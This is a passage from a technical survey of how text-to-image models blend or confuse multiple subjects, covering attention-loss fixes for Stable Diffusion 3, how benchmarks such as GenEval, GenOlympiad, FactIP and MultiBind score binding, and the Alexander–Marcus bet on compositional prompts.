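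Wei and colleagues recorded the attention between each subject's word and the image patches to find out what goes wrong. They found three problems, which they call ambiguities, and wrote a loss for each. As in Attend-and-Excite, their method changes the latent in the early steps to reduce these losses.

**Between blocks.** The network consists of 24 blocks, which process the picture one after another at every step. For "a frog and a bench", attention to the two words separates from the fifth block onwards. For a bear and a panda, it was still confused in blocks 5 to 8 and became clear only in blocks 9 to 12. By then the early blocks had already added the wrong features, and the picture showed two pandas. The loss pulls the early maps towards the later ones:

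$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{e \,\in\, \{\text{CLIP},\,\text{T5}\}} \Big(1 - \cos\big(A_i^{e}[5\text{–}8],\; A_i^{e}[9\text{–}12]\big)\Big)$$

N is the number of subjects, and A_i^e[5–8] is the attention map for subject i's word, as encoded by e, averaged over blocks 5 to 8. The software treats the later map as fixed, so only the early one has to change. When Wei and colleagues instead pulled the later maps towards the early ones, their example pictures got somewhat worse, which supports the idea that the later blocks are the better guide.

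**Between encoders.** Each word has a CLIP version and a T5 version, and the two can act on different places. For "a cat and a dog", they disagreed about where each animal should be, and the picture came out wrong. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) found a similar difference in Stable Diffusion 3 models. CLIP's maps were usually compact, while T5's spread to related things, so that "blue sky" also acted on the sea. Wei and colleagues had no way of knowing which encoder was right, so their loss only rewards agreement:

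$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \cos\big(A_i^{\text{CLIP}}[9\text{–}12],\; A_i^{\text{T5}}[9\text{–}12]\big)\Big)$$

**Between similar subjects.** For a duck and a goose, the two encoders agreed, but the attention for both birds gathered in the same place. The third loss penalises this overlap for every pair of subjects i and j:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \sum_{i<j}\;\sum_{e,\,f \,\in\, \{\text{CLIP},\,\text{T5}\}} \hat{A}_i^{e} \cdot \hat{A}_j^{f}$$

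The hats indicate normalised maps from blocks 9 to 12. The dot product is large when two maps have high values at the same patches. Unlike SynGen's loss, this one doesn't need adjectives, so it would apply to "Batman and Superman". It would also push the two men apart, which might make it harder to show them shaking hands.

With three or more subjects, these losses often weren't enough. At the fifth of 28 steps, the software therefore checks how much of each subject's region also belongs to another subject. If any subject's share is above 20%, it starts again from the original noise, with an extra penalty that keeps the subject with the largest overlap out of the shared area. If the regions still overlap, it rejects the seed. The software restarted for 0.4% of pictures with two subjects and 42.1% of pictures with four.

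Wei and colleagues compared their method with Attend-and-Excite and two 2024 methods, EBAMA and CONFORM, that also keep the subjects' attention apart. The table lists the detector's score first, then GPT-4o mini's.

| Method | Two subjects | Three subjects | Four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 53.1% / 68.2% | 37.9% / 31.2% | 33.1% / 22.5% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 54.8% / 69.9% | 41.2% / 33.8% | 34.0% / 24.2% |
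| EBAMA | 58.8% / 89.1% | 49.1% / 55.9% | 41.0% / 37.7% |
| CONFORM | 61.9% / 89.5% | 57.1% / 72.1% | 42.4% / 43.7% |
| Wei and colleagues, all seeds | 68.8% / 90.9% | 66.7% / 80.2% | 52.7% / 58.5% |
| Wei and colleagues, without rejected seeds | 68.8% / 90.9% | 67.8% / 83.9% | 60.8% / 68.7% |

Attend-and-Excite barely helped, probably because its loss doesn't keep the subjects apart. Methods that separate the subjects did much better. This fits the earlier SynGen results and suggests that overlapping attention still causes failures in the newer design.

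The last row makes the method look better because it leaves out pictures that the software predicted would fail. With four subjects, leaving them out raised the detector's score from 52.7% to 60.8%. Even if every rejected picture would have scored zero, the software must have discarded at least 13% of the seeds to do this. A user who doesn't mind trying another seed may not care, but the row above is the fairer comparison with the other methods.

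Wei and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time for three subjects. The block loss raised the detector's score by 8.3 points, the overlap loss by 8.6, and the encoder loss by only about 2.5, to 57.3%. Restarting added another 9.4 points. The order in which the parts were added may affect these numbers, but disagreement between the encoders looks like the smallest of the three problems. The other two arise in the denoising network, where the 2024 work on Bounded Attention had found the problem in older models.

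The three losses slow generation. A picture took 20.4 seconds with Stable Diffusion 3 alone, 68.7 with the three losses and 118.6 if the software had to restart.

### What the success rates count

Both judges checked only whether every subject was present, so neither measured blending. GPT-4o mini answered yes or no to whether the picture contained, for example, a chicken, a duck and a goose. A picture of a chicken, a duck with a goose's neck and a goose with a duck's bill could easily get a yes.

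The detector's score doesn't require the two subjects to be in different places. For each subject, the detector gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The picture scores 0 if any confidence is 0, and 1 if all of them are above a threshold (0.5 for two subjects, 0.4 for three or four). Otherwise it scores the average confidence. If the detector gave one odd-looking bird 0.6 for "duck" and 0.55 for "goose" (invented numbers), this single hybrid would score 1, because both confidences are above 0.5.

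The averaging also gives partial credit. If four animals get 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the picture scores 0.475, although the fourth animal is probably missing. GPT-4o mini would most likely answer no, for a score of 0. This may be why the detector gave Stable Diffusion 3 a higher rate than GPT-4o mini did for four subjects, but a lower rate for two. Wei and colleagues also dropped prompts from the detector's results if every method scored below 20%, assuming the detector couldn't recognise the subjects.

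The detector's and GPT-4o mini's scores differ most in how much the fixes help. For two subjects, EBAMA gained 5.7 points on the detector's score and 20.9 on GPT-4o mini's. Both scores put the methods in the same order. In a user study, 32 people with a background in computer vision also put Wei and colleagues' method first, choosing its pictures 73% of the time. But they preferred EBAMA (13%) to CONFORM (10%), perhaps because the study also asked about visual quality, which CONFORM tends to lower. So the finding that Wei and colleagues' method does best is more trustworthy than any single percentage. How often Stable Diffusion 3 blends two similar subjects remains unknown.

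### Position words and the language model Gemma

CCG Diffusion, a method Yamaki and colleagues published in October 2026, provides indirect evidence about what a stronger text encoder can do. It runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP, and on Sana, which uses Gemma 2, a language model from Google. The method parses the prompt to find which adjective belongs to which noun, using a grammar in which each word's category specifies what it can combine with.

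When a prompt joins two described things with "and", CCG Diffusion adds text at the start that places one on the left and the other on the right. It also steers the attention of each phrase into its half of the picture, and changes the latent more when the prompt mentions colours or materials. Yamaki and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured the drop in score on T2I-CompBench++, a standard set of prompts. Scores run from 0 to 1.

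| Removed part | Stable Diffusion: colour | shape | texture | Sana: colour | shape | texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position text | −0.021 | −0.035 | −0.016 | −0.065 | −0.044 | −0.022 |
| Steering into halves | −0.030 | −0.014 | −0.011 | −0.006 | −0.002 | −0.003 |

The position text helped colour binding about three times as much on Sana as on Stable Diffusion, though the difference was much smaller for shape and texture. Steering attention helped on Stable Diffusion, but on Sana its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Yamaki and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma represents the instruction about left and right well while CLIP represents it poorly.

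Their test of ambiguous sentences points the same way. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child may have the telescope. CCG Diffusion rewrites the sentence to remove the ambiguity, for example by moving "with a telescope" to the front. The rewriting changes word order more than word choice. Without it, the share of pictures with the intended meaning fell by 18.0 percentage points on Sana and by 4.1 on Stable Diffusion, where the drop could be chance. The smaller drop is what we would expect if Stable Diffusion's encoder largely ignores word order.

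The encoder is only one of many differences between the two models. Sana also has a newer denoising network and different training data, and a model trained on captions that mention positions might follow the extra text better with any encoder. Yamaki and colleagues didn't test the encoder's effect by swapping it while keeping everything else the same.

Gemma did not make the other fixes unnecessary either. Unmodified Sana scored 0.680 for colour, compared with Stable Diffusion's 0.379, and adding SynGen raised Sana's score to 0.802. SynGen changes only the latent, not the text vectors, so a good part of Sana's remaining errors must be correctable in the denoising network.

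CCG Diffusion adds its position text only when both things have a modifier, so it would leave "Batman and Superman" unchanged. A user could type similar text by hand, such as "On the left side, Batman. On the right side, Superman. Batman and Superman shaking hands." The Sana results suggest that this should work better on models with a language-model encoder. But Gemma processes text from left to right, as CLIP's text encoder does, so the vector for "Superman" can still contain some information about "Batman".

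## 2025 and 2026: current models on text-only prompts

In 2025 the best image generators almost always passed the standard tests of simple prompts, such as a red dog beside a blue chair. But those tests cover colours, counts and everyday objects, not named characters like Batman and Superman, so a high score may not mean that a model can draw two such characters without blending them.

### How software scores binding

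Two tests from 2023 became standard. T2I-CompBench puts questions to BLIP, a vision model that can answer questions about a picture. For "a green bench and a red car", the software asks about the green bench and the red car separately, and multiplies the probabilities that BLIP assigns to the answer "yes":

$$\text{score} = \prod_i P(\text{yes} \mid \text{image},\ \text{phrase}_i)$$

If BLIP gives 0.9 for the green bench and 0.3 for the red car (invented numbers), the picture scores their product, 0.27. Separate questions are more reliable than one question about the whole caption, because models like BLIP sometimes give a high score to a caption with its adjectives swapped. The test has separate groups of prompts for colour, shape and texture. An extended version, T2I-CompBench++, adds prompts about counting and about which object is in front of another. Its scores are averages of probabilities,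 so Sana's 0.680 for colour doesn't mean that 68% of its pictures were right.

GenEval, by Ghosh and colleagues, uses an object detector instead. Its 553 prompts cover single objects, pairs, colours, counts, positions and the colours of two objects. The detector finds each object and its outline, the software blanks out the background, and CLIP picks the best match from a list of colours. Comparing the scores for colouring one object and two objects isolates binding. Stable Diffusion XL scores 85% for colouring a single object, according to *DraCo* (2025), but it got both colours right in only 23% of its pictures of two objects.

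Neither method would work well on two superheroes. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, which has a single category for people, so it would detect two people even if their costumes were wrong. BLIP could answer questions about Batman and Superman, but it might count a hybrid as both, as the judges did with similar subjects in Stable Diffusion 3.

### Why GenEval's scores went wrong

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared GenEval's verdicts with people's in *GenEval 2*. They collected 23,226 judgements of pictures from eight models, with three people judging each picture, and used the majority verdict. The table shows the percentage of pictures that passed for six of the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is the Google model better known as Nano Banana, and Qwen-Image is Alibaba's.

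| Model | GenEval's verdict | People's verdict | People's verdict, prompts rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval was accurate to within about three points for the older models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. The detector and CLIP stayed the same while the pictures changed, which Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. GenEval also had some faults from the start. If an object has holes, the background shows through and can spoil the colour check. If a suitcase stands under a table, the two overlap so much that the software may reject a correct picture.

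Even at a fixed rate, such errors matter more as models improve. GenEval failed 24.6% of Gemini's pictures, but people failed only 6.9%, so at least 72% of GenEval's rejections were mistakes. *EPIC* (2026) reports something similar for its own method of improving pictures. Of 227 pictures that GenEval rejected, the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct. That audit covered only rejected pictures, so it doesn't measure how often GenEval accepts a bad one.

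The errors also affect rankings. GenEval scored Gemini six points below Qwen-Image, while people rated it slightly higher. Many papers claim progress based on gains of two or three points.

The last column shows how much it helps to have a language model expand the prompts first, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3. FLUX.1-dev rose from 73.1% to 95.3%. People judged the pictures against the original prompts, so the added detail didn't itself make the test easier to pass.

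### Prompts with many requirements

Kamath and colleagues then built a harder test, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts that each contain three to ten requirements (objects, attributes, relations or counts). "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Templates combine the words mostly at random, producing prompts such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". The templates also avoid a weakness of T2I-CompBench, where a language model wrote some of the prompts and one of them describes the flavours of an aged wine, which a picture can't show.

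People ticked off the requirements that each picture met, on half of the prompts. These are the percentages with rewritten prompts:

| Model | Requirements met | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.7 | 19.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 80.4 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 32.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 85.3 | 35.8 |

Most of the drop in the right-hand column occurs because a picture must meet every requirement in its prompt to count. A model that meets each requirement 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, would get 62% of the prompts with three requirements entirely right and 20% of those with ten. Its average over the whole test would be 38%, close to Qwen-Image's 35.8%. Qwen-Image and Gemini differ by about 14 pictures in 400, which could easily be chance.

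Recent models did very well on objects and fairly well on attributes. Many of the remaining attribute errors were binding errors, in which the model gave a feature to the wrong object. Counting, positions and verbs that link two animals, such as "chasing", were much harder. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but arranged them correctly only 60%. The test contains no handshakes, but a handshake also links two figures, so the results suggest that a model could draw Batman's and Superman's costumes correctly and still get their handshake wrong.

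For everyday use, Kamath and colleagues replaced the human judges with Soft-TIFA, which asks a vision model one question per requirement and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct answers. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 (invented numbers), the ordinary average is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.52, so one clear failure lowers the score more. Soft-TIFA ranked a correct picture above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, but its scores tend to be too high. It gave Gemini 44.6 without rewriting, while people found only 31.0% of Gemini's pictures entirely correct.

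Even a good automatic score varies from run to run. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which tests a training method on recent models, estimates that the overall score of FLUX.2-klein, a small model in the FLUX.2 family, varies by about 2.4 points on this scale with one picture per prompt. A two-point lead based on single pictures is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another. With four pictures per prompt, the estimated variation falls to 1.2 points.

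All of this concerns models that have strong text encoders or use a language model to rewrite the prompt. Older models that depend on CLIP still have the problems seen in 2022. *TIE* examined 220 Stable Diffusion pictures that contained both requested objects and found that the object named later was much more likely to have lost its attribute or received the wrong one.

### The newest systems on the hardest prompts

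The newest scores, from October 2026, measure more than binding. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 prompts that they expected the best models to fail, such as requests for 23 dice that add up to 131 or a compass needle that points at the setting sun. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every hard requirement, while the relaxed score gives partial credit.

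| Model | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| FLUX.2 pro (Black Forest Labs) | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| FLUX.2 dev (Black Forest Labs) | 3.5 | 10.3 |

These low scores don't contradict the scores of 90% and more on GenEval, because the two tests use very different prompts. GenOlympiad has no separate score for binding. The closest of its nine categories covers consistency across a picture, for example whether a character keeps the same hat, clothes and rings in every panel of a comic. In that category, Nano Banana Pro got a strict score of 24.4, GPT-Image-2.5 got 9.8 and FLUX.2 pro got 1.9.

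Hu and colleagues also had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. This raised its strict score from 14.9 to 33.0 overall and from 9.8 to 27.2 for consistency. A second rewriting program, PromptEnhancer, made almost no difference. Much of the gain came from prompts that require a calculation, such as choosing the numbers on dice, which a language model can do before the image model draws anything. Rewriting helped little with spatial arrangements.

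OpenAI released GPT Image 2.6 in November 2026, after these tests. Most of the models discussed so far make a picture by removing noise, but OpenAI's GPT Image models build it piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it. The experiments on attention in Stable Diffusion and FLUX therefore don't show how a GPT Image model would mix two heroes.

### The bet about compositional prompts

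When DALL-E 2 mixed up its red and blue cubes, people disagreed about what the failure meant. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed in June 2022 that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" these failures. A commenter called Vitor replied that the model failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that fixing the failures might be as hard as building general AI. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a July 2025 post on the blog, gives the terms of the $100 bet that followed. The best image model of June 2025 would make ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

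The first attempts, from 2022, got none of the five right. In one, the astronaut wore the lipstick, and another blended the characters into a creature that was half fox and half astronaut. Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and graders at the data-labelling company Surge AI accepted only one of the five. In January 2024 the same company accepted two from DALL-E 3. On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won.

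The terms did not require much reliability. A model that draws a given prompt correctly 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten pictures, and about a 99% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required. A model that draws each picture correctly half the time would get five in a row right only 3% of the time.

Alexander argues more broadly that there is no sharp line between matching patterns and understanding. Models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call the deepest ones understanding. Alexander admits that GPT-4o still failed a longer prompt with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, and a raven holding a key. Alexander compares this to a person who can't remember all of a long instruction after hearing it once, and expects that a model able to plan, draw a part and check it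 would do better.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, or a company could have trained on similar examples. Success on known prompts also doesn't establish a general ability. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits built into large language models.

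The later tests support part of each position. GenEval 2 came out after the models it tested, so they can't have trained on its prompts. They still met about 85% of the requirements, which is hard to explain by memorised prompts. But the same models got at most 36% of the prompts entirely right, and in October 2026 it was indeed easy to find failures by looking for hard prompts. Marcus's prediction covers another year.

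Marcus's example also mixes several difficulties. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel too many. The model drew ordinary bodies or miscounted, but none of these errors gave one character's feature to another, so a model could fail this prompt and still keep Batman and Superman apart.

### What these tests reveal about named characters

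None of the tests above is built around pairs of named characters. The closest test is an older one, *T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024). It covers 1,600 specific things, including dog breeds, car models and 132 people, such as Taylor Swift and Barack Obama, and its prompts don't describe how they look. In the hardest part, the prompt names two of them and often has them interact. The language model GPT-4o compares each one with a reference picture for shape, colour, texture and details, then judges how well the generated picture combines the two.

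Few of these prompts can name two people. If the software had picked pairs at random, both would be people in about 0.7% of cases (132/1,600, squared), or fewer than ten prompts. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to discard implausible combinations, which may have changed that number. The test mostly covers pairs such as a person and a dog, or a dog and a hat.

Huang and colleagues took 100 of the hardest prompts and replaced the specific names with general words, such as "Basset hound dog" with "dog". FLUX.1-dev's score for drawing the things correctly rose from 55.3 to 84.3, and its score for combining them rose from 54.8 to 82.3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 gained less, rising from 65.0 to 85.3 for drawing and from 69.5 to 75.5 for combining. Specific names therefore make a pair harder to draw, and part of the reason is surely that a dog of any breed is correct when the prompt is for a "dog".

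Huang and colleagues also added descriptions of each thing's appearance to the prompts, which is the closest any of these studies comes to describing the cowl and the S. On prompts that named two things, this raised FLUX.1-dev's score for combining them from 63.8 to 72.6 but lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5's from 75.5 to 64.7. They suspect that the longer prompts made it harder for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to follow the instructions. Describing both heroes' appearance is therefore worth trying, but it can make the picture worse.

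The researchers looked through the pictures and found four kinds of error, one of which was mixed features. When a prompt named an Egyptian Mau cat and a basset hound, models often mixed the two animals' traits. The researchers didn't count how often this happened. GPT-4o's scores would drop for a mixed animal, but also for an animal the image model had never learned, so they can't be used to tell blending from drift.

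FactIP, a newer test, provides better evidence on whether models have learned individual characters. *Unify-Agent* (Chen, Shou and colleagues, March 2026) introduced the test, which has 2,462 prompts about celebrities, characters from animation, comics and games, and things such as toys, food and landmarks. Each prompt focuses on one subject, so FactIP can't measure blending between two. A multimodal model, Seed2.0, judges each picture by comparing it with two real images of the subject. Likeness makes up 75% of the score, and sharpness, content and looks make up the rest. The scores below, out of 100, come from a sample of 500 prompts.

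| Model | Celebrities | Animation | Comics | All 12 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| Seedream 5 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | 68.8 | 64.5 | 64.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 61.9 | 69.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.0 | 61.4 | 54.6 | 66.7 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 54.2 | 52.9 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 52.5 | 56.3 | 50.8 | 55.4 |
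| FLUX.1-dev | 36.1 | 21.4 | 31.9 | 28.9 |

Low total scores overstate how well a model draws named characters, because a good-looking picture of the wrong person still earns points. FLUX.1-dev usually draws someone who doesn't look like the requested character. It scored only 17.0 for likeness across the six groups of characters and people, and more than half of its total for those groups came from the other qualities.

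Nano Banana Pro did best on GenOlympiad's difficult instructions but scored well below Nano Banana 2 here. Following a complicated prompt and drawing the right face seem to be partly separate abilities, and a picture of two named characters needs both. The Seedream scores may be biased, because ByteDance makes both Seedream and the judge.

Models probably score lower on FactIP than they would on Batman and Superman, because Chen and colleagues removed very common subjects. Their system adds web searches to Bagel, an open model. This raised Bagel's score from 50.9 to 73.2, but only to 56.2 without image search. For little-known characters, most of the gain came from finding pictures of them.

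These tests don't measure how often models blend named characters. That would require comparing each drawn figure with both originals over many seeds, as MultiBind does for photographs supplied with the prompt. For prompts that give only names, there is little evidence beyond small counts, such as the ten pictures of Obama with Jackie Chan from early Stable Diffusion.

### Refusals

Companies' restrictions on whom a model may draw make such a test harder to run. Huang and colleagues left people out of their evaluation of DALL-E 3 because policy restricted pictures of individuals. DALL-E 3 scored 71.3 for drawing two named things correctly, higher than any other unaided model in the test, but the average doesn't show whether its prompts were easier or harder than the other models'. The prompts left out are the ones closest to two named characters. Alexander and Vitor had run into a similar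 limit in 2022, when some image models refused to draw humans, and agreed that robots could stand in for them.

How researchers count refusals can change the result considerably. In an invented example, a model gets 100 prompts that each name two celebrities. It refuses 30, blends the faces in 7 pictures, and draws the other 63 correctly. Its success rate is 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they are left out. The 90% figure describes the model's ability better only if the refused pairs would have been about as easy to draw as the rest. That seems unlikely for celebrities, because a filter is more likely to recognise the names of famous people, whose faces the model has also learned best.

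## 2025 and 2026: characters supplied as reference images

Many current generators accept pictures along with the prompt, so a user who wants two characters together can supply a reference image of each. The prompt then describes the scene and what each character does, for example "Subject A, from image 1, shakes hands with Subject B, from image 2". The user doesn't have to train a LoRA for each character first.

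With a reference image, the model no longer needs to have learned a character's appearance in training. It can draw the hero of an unpublished comic, and it is less likely to make up a face for a name it never learned.

The model still has to keep two sets of looks apart. Research models built on FLUX split each reference image into patches and add them to the joint attention, alongside the prompt's tokens and the new picture's patches. A reference of 320 by 320 pixels becomes 400 patches. A patch on the new Superman's chest can draw on all 800 patches of the two references, and both references show a muscular chest with an emblem in the middle. If the patch matches both chests about equally well, it receives a mixture, as it would with two names. The model also has to connect "Subject A" in the prompt to the right reference image. Google and OpenAI have published little about how their models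 do this, so outsiders must judge them mostly by their pictures.

### How MultiBind detects a blend

MultiBind, published by Tian and colleagues in March 2026, gives the most detailed counts of these errors. It is built from 508 real photographs of two to four people each, 1,527 people in total. Software cut out every person. Google's Nano Banana Pro then redrew each one at full length, standing, with a standard expression, and filled in the background where the people had been. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, described the photograph, and a program turned the description into a prompt with a separate block for each subject. The prompts average 474 words. The model under test must rebuild the photograph from the portraits, the empty background and the prompt.

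The software then finds the people in the new picture and pairs them with the people in the photograph, usually from left to right. It compares every drawn person with every real one by face, overall appearance (including clothing), pose and expression. It compares faces using face-recognition software, which gives a similarity of 1 for identical pictures and values near 0 for unrelated people.

Some people look alike in real life, so a faithful drawing of one brother will also resemble the other. MultiBind corrects for this by subtracting the similarity that was there already:

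$$\Delta_{ij} = S^{\text{drawn}}_{ij} - S^{\text{real}}_{ij}$$

The first term is the similarity between drawn person i and real person j, and the second is the similarity between real persons i and j. When i and j are the same person, Δ measures how much of their own looks the drawn person lost. When they are different people, a positive Δ means drawn person i looks more like real person j than real person i does.

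Tian and colleagues chose the cut-offs for Δ that best reproduced human annotators' labels for 3,664 pairs of people. A drawn face counts as matching its own original if Δ is at least −0.91, and as matching another person if Δ is at least 0.11.

Suppose that a photograph shows two men, A and B, whose real faces have a similarity of 0.10. A drawn face then matches its own original at a similarity of 0.09 or more (1 − 0.91) and the other man at 0.21 or more (0.10 + 0.11). Here are five possible pictures, with invented similarities:

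| Drawn A, compared with A and B | Drawn B, compared with A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.12 | 0.11 and 0.40 | Both correct |
| 0.30 and 0.28 | 0.27 and 0.31 | Blending |
| 0.04 and 0.35 | 0.33 and 0.05 | Swap |
| 0.42 and 0.12 | 0.38 and 0.06 | Dominance by A |
| 0.45 and 0.12 | 0.08 and 0.05 | A correct, B drifted |

In the second picture, each drawn man matches both originals. In the third, each matches only the other man's original. In the fourth, both match only A. In the last, the drawn B matches neither original.

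The counts don't always match what a viewer would call blending, dominance or a swap. If drawn A were a hybrid and drawn B were correct, both figures would match B, so the picture would count as dominance as well as blending. If a model drew both men perfectly but in each other's places, the left-to-right pairing would record a swap, so MultiBind's swap rates include some people who are only in the wrong position.

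The cut-off for a man's own face is also very lenient, so a face counted as correct may still be a poor likeness. Even the best model's faces had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the originals, partly because the faces are small. At least half of the photographs are no more than 500 pixels on their longer side, and the models were given only a redrawn version of each person.

The face measure agrees fairly well with human judgments. Given one pair that annotators had labelled as confused and one they hadn't, it ranked the two correctly about 85% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69% of the time and GPT-5.2 61% when they judged the pictures directly.

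### Faces blend more often than clothes

The table shows the main results as percentages. The columns on correct and drifted faces count people, and the others count images.

| Model | Faces correct | Faces drifted | Images with a blended face | Images with blended appearance | Images with swapped appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 84.0 | 2.8 | 25.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 82.3 | 4.9 | 24.4 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
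| Seedream 4.5 | 58.6 | 5.3 | 53.7 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| HunyuanImage-3 | 38.7 | 45.6 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 43.7 | 20.1 | 31.5 | 24.9 | 22.9 |
| OmniGen2 | 41.9 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 23.7 | 18.9 |

Even the two best models produced a blended face in about a quarter of their images. They still got more than 80% of individual faces right, because an image contains three people on average and one blended face is enough for the whole image to count as blended. Seedream 4.5 blended faces in more than half of its images. It lost few faces altogether, so it evidently used the portraits but often gave a person part of someone else's face.

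The three leading models rarely blended appearance. Clothes cover more of the picture than faces do, and the prompts also describe each person's most noticeable features, which is much easier for a red jacket than for a face. Some of the gap between clothes and faces may come from the measurements, because each feature has its own cut-offs.

The appearance results are more relevant to Batman and Superman, whose capes, emblems and boots all count as appearance. But MultiBind includes no fictional characters, and the people in it wore ordinary clothes, which probably differ from one another more than two superhero costumes do.

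HunyuanImage-3 has the lowest rate of face blending, 15.8%, but this is because its likenesses are poor. A face counts as blended only if it matches at least two real people, and 45.6% of HunyuanImage-3's faces matched nobody. Their average similarity to the right person was 0.08, just under the cut-off of 0.09. The model preserved appearance much better, but it blended people's appearances in 21.2% of its images, at least three times as often as each of the three leading models.

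Measures of the whole picture miss most of this blending. Tian and colleagues used CLIP to compare each generated picture with its photograph. Seedream 4.5 scored 0.85 and GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.84, although Seedream blended faces in more than twice as many images.

Expressions also spread from one person to another. Even the three leading models blended them in 9% to 14% of images, so a smile meant for one person may appear faintly on another. Poses were rarely blended, and mostly failed by drifting from the requested pose. The best model got 68% of poses right.

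The ranking may favour Nano Banana Pro, which came first, because it also drew the portraits. Tian and colleagues checked for this on a smaller set of images by having GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 4.5 redraw the portraits. The table gives the percentage of images with a blended face.

| Model tested | Portraits by Nano Banana Pro | Portraits by GPT-Image-1.5 | Portraits by Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
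| Nano Banana Pro | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.1 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 21.5 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 51.3 | 36.7 | 40.5 |

Seedream 4.5 blended faces more often than the other two models regardless of who drew the portraits, but the gap shrank considerably when the portraits changed. The models' ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Newer versions of the tested models

Several of these models already have successors. OpenAI followed GPT-Image-1.5 with GPT-Image-2, 2.5 and 2.6, Google released Nano Banana 2, ByteDance released Seedream 5.0, and Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.0. MultiBind's published results don't cover these newer models, so its percentages describe models from late 2025.

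*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that gives some idea of the progress since then. It has 2,390 tasks, most of which combine things or transfer features from two to four reference images. Gemini 3 Pro answers a list of yes-or-no questions about each picture, and its answers agreed with those of human annotators 85% of the time. The table shows how often it answered "yes" when asked whether details from the references survived, and the overall score on tasks that put people, animals or objects from separate images into one scene.

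| Model | Details preserved | Combining subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 72.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 87.4 | 91.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 84.6 | 84.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 73.4 | 77.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 74.0 | 77.9 |

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-Image-2, improved a great deal. Google's scored slightly lower than Nano Banana Pro, and ByteDance's barely changed (the test didn't include Seedream 4.5). A blended face and a face that drifted from its reference image would both lower the score for details, so GPT-Image-2's gain doesn't prove that it blends less.

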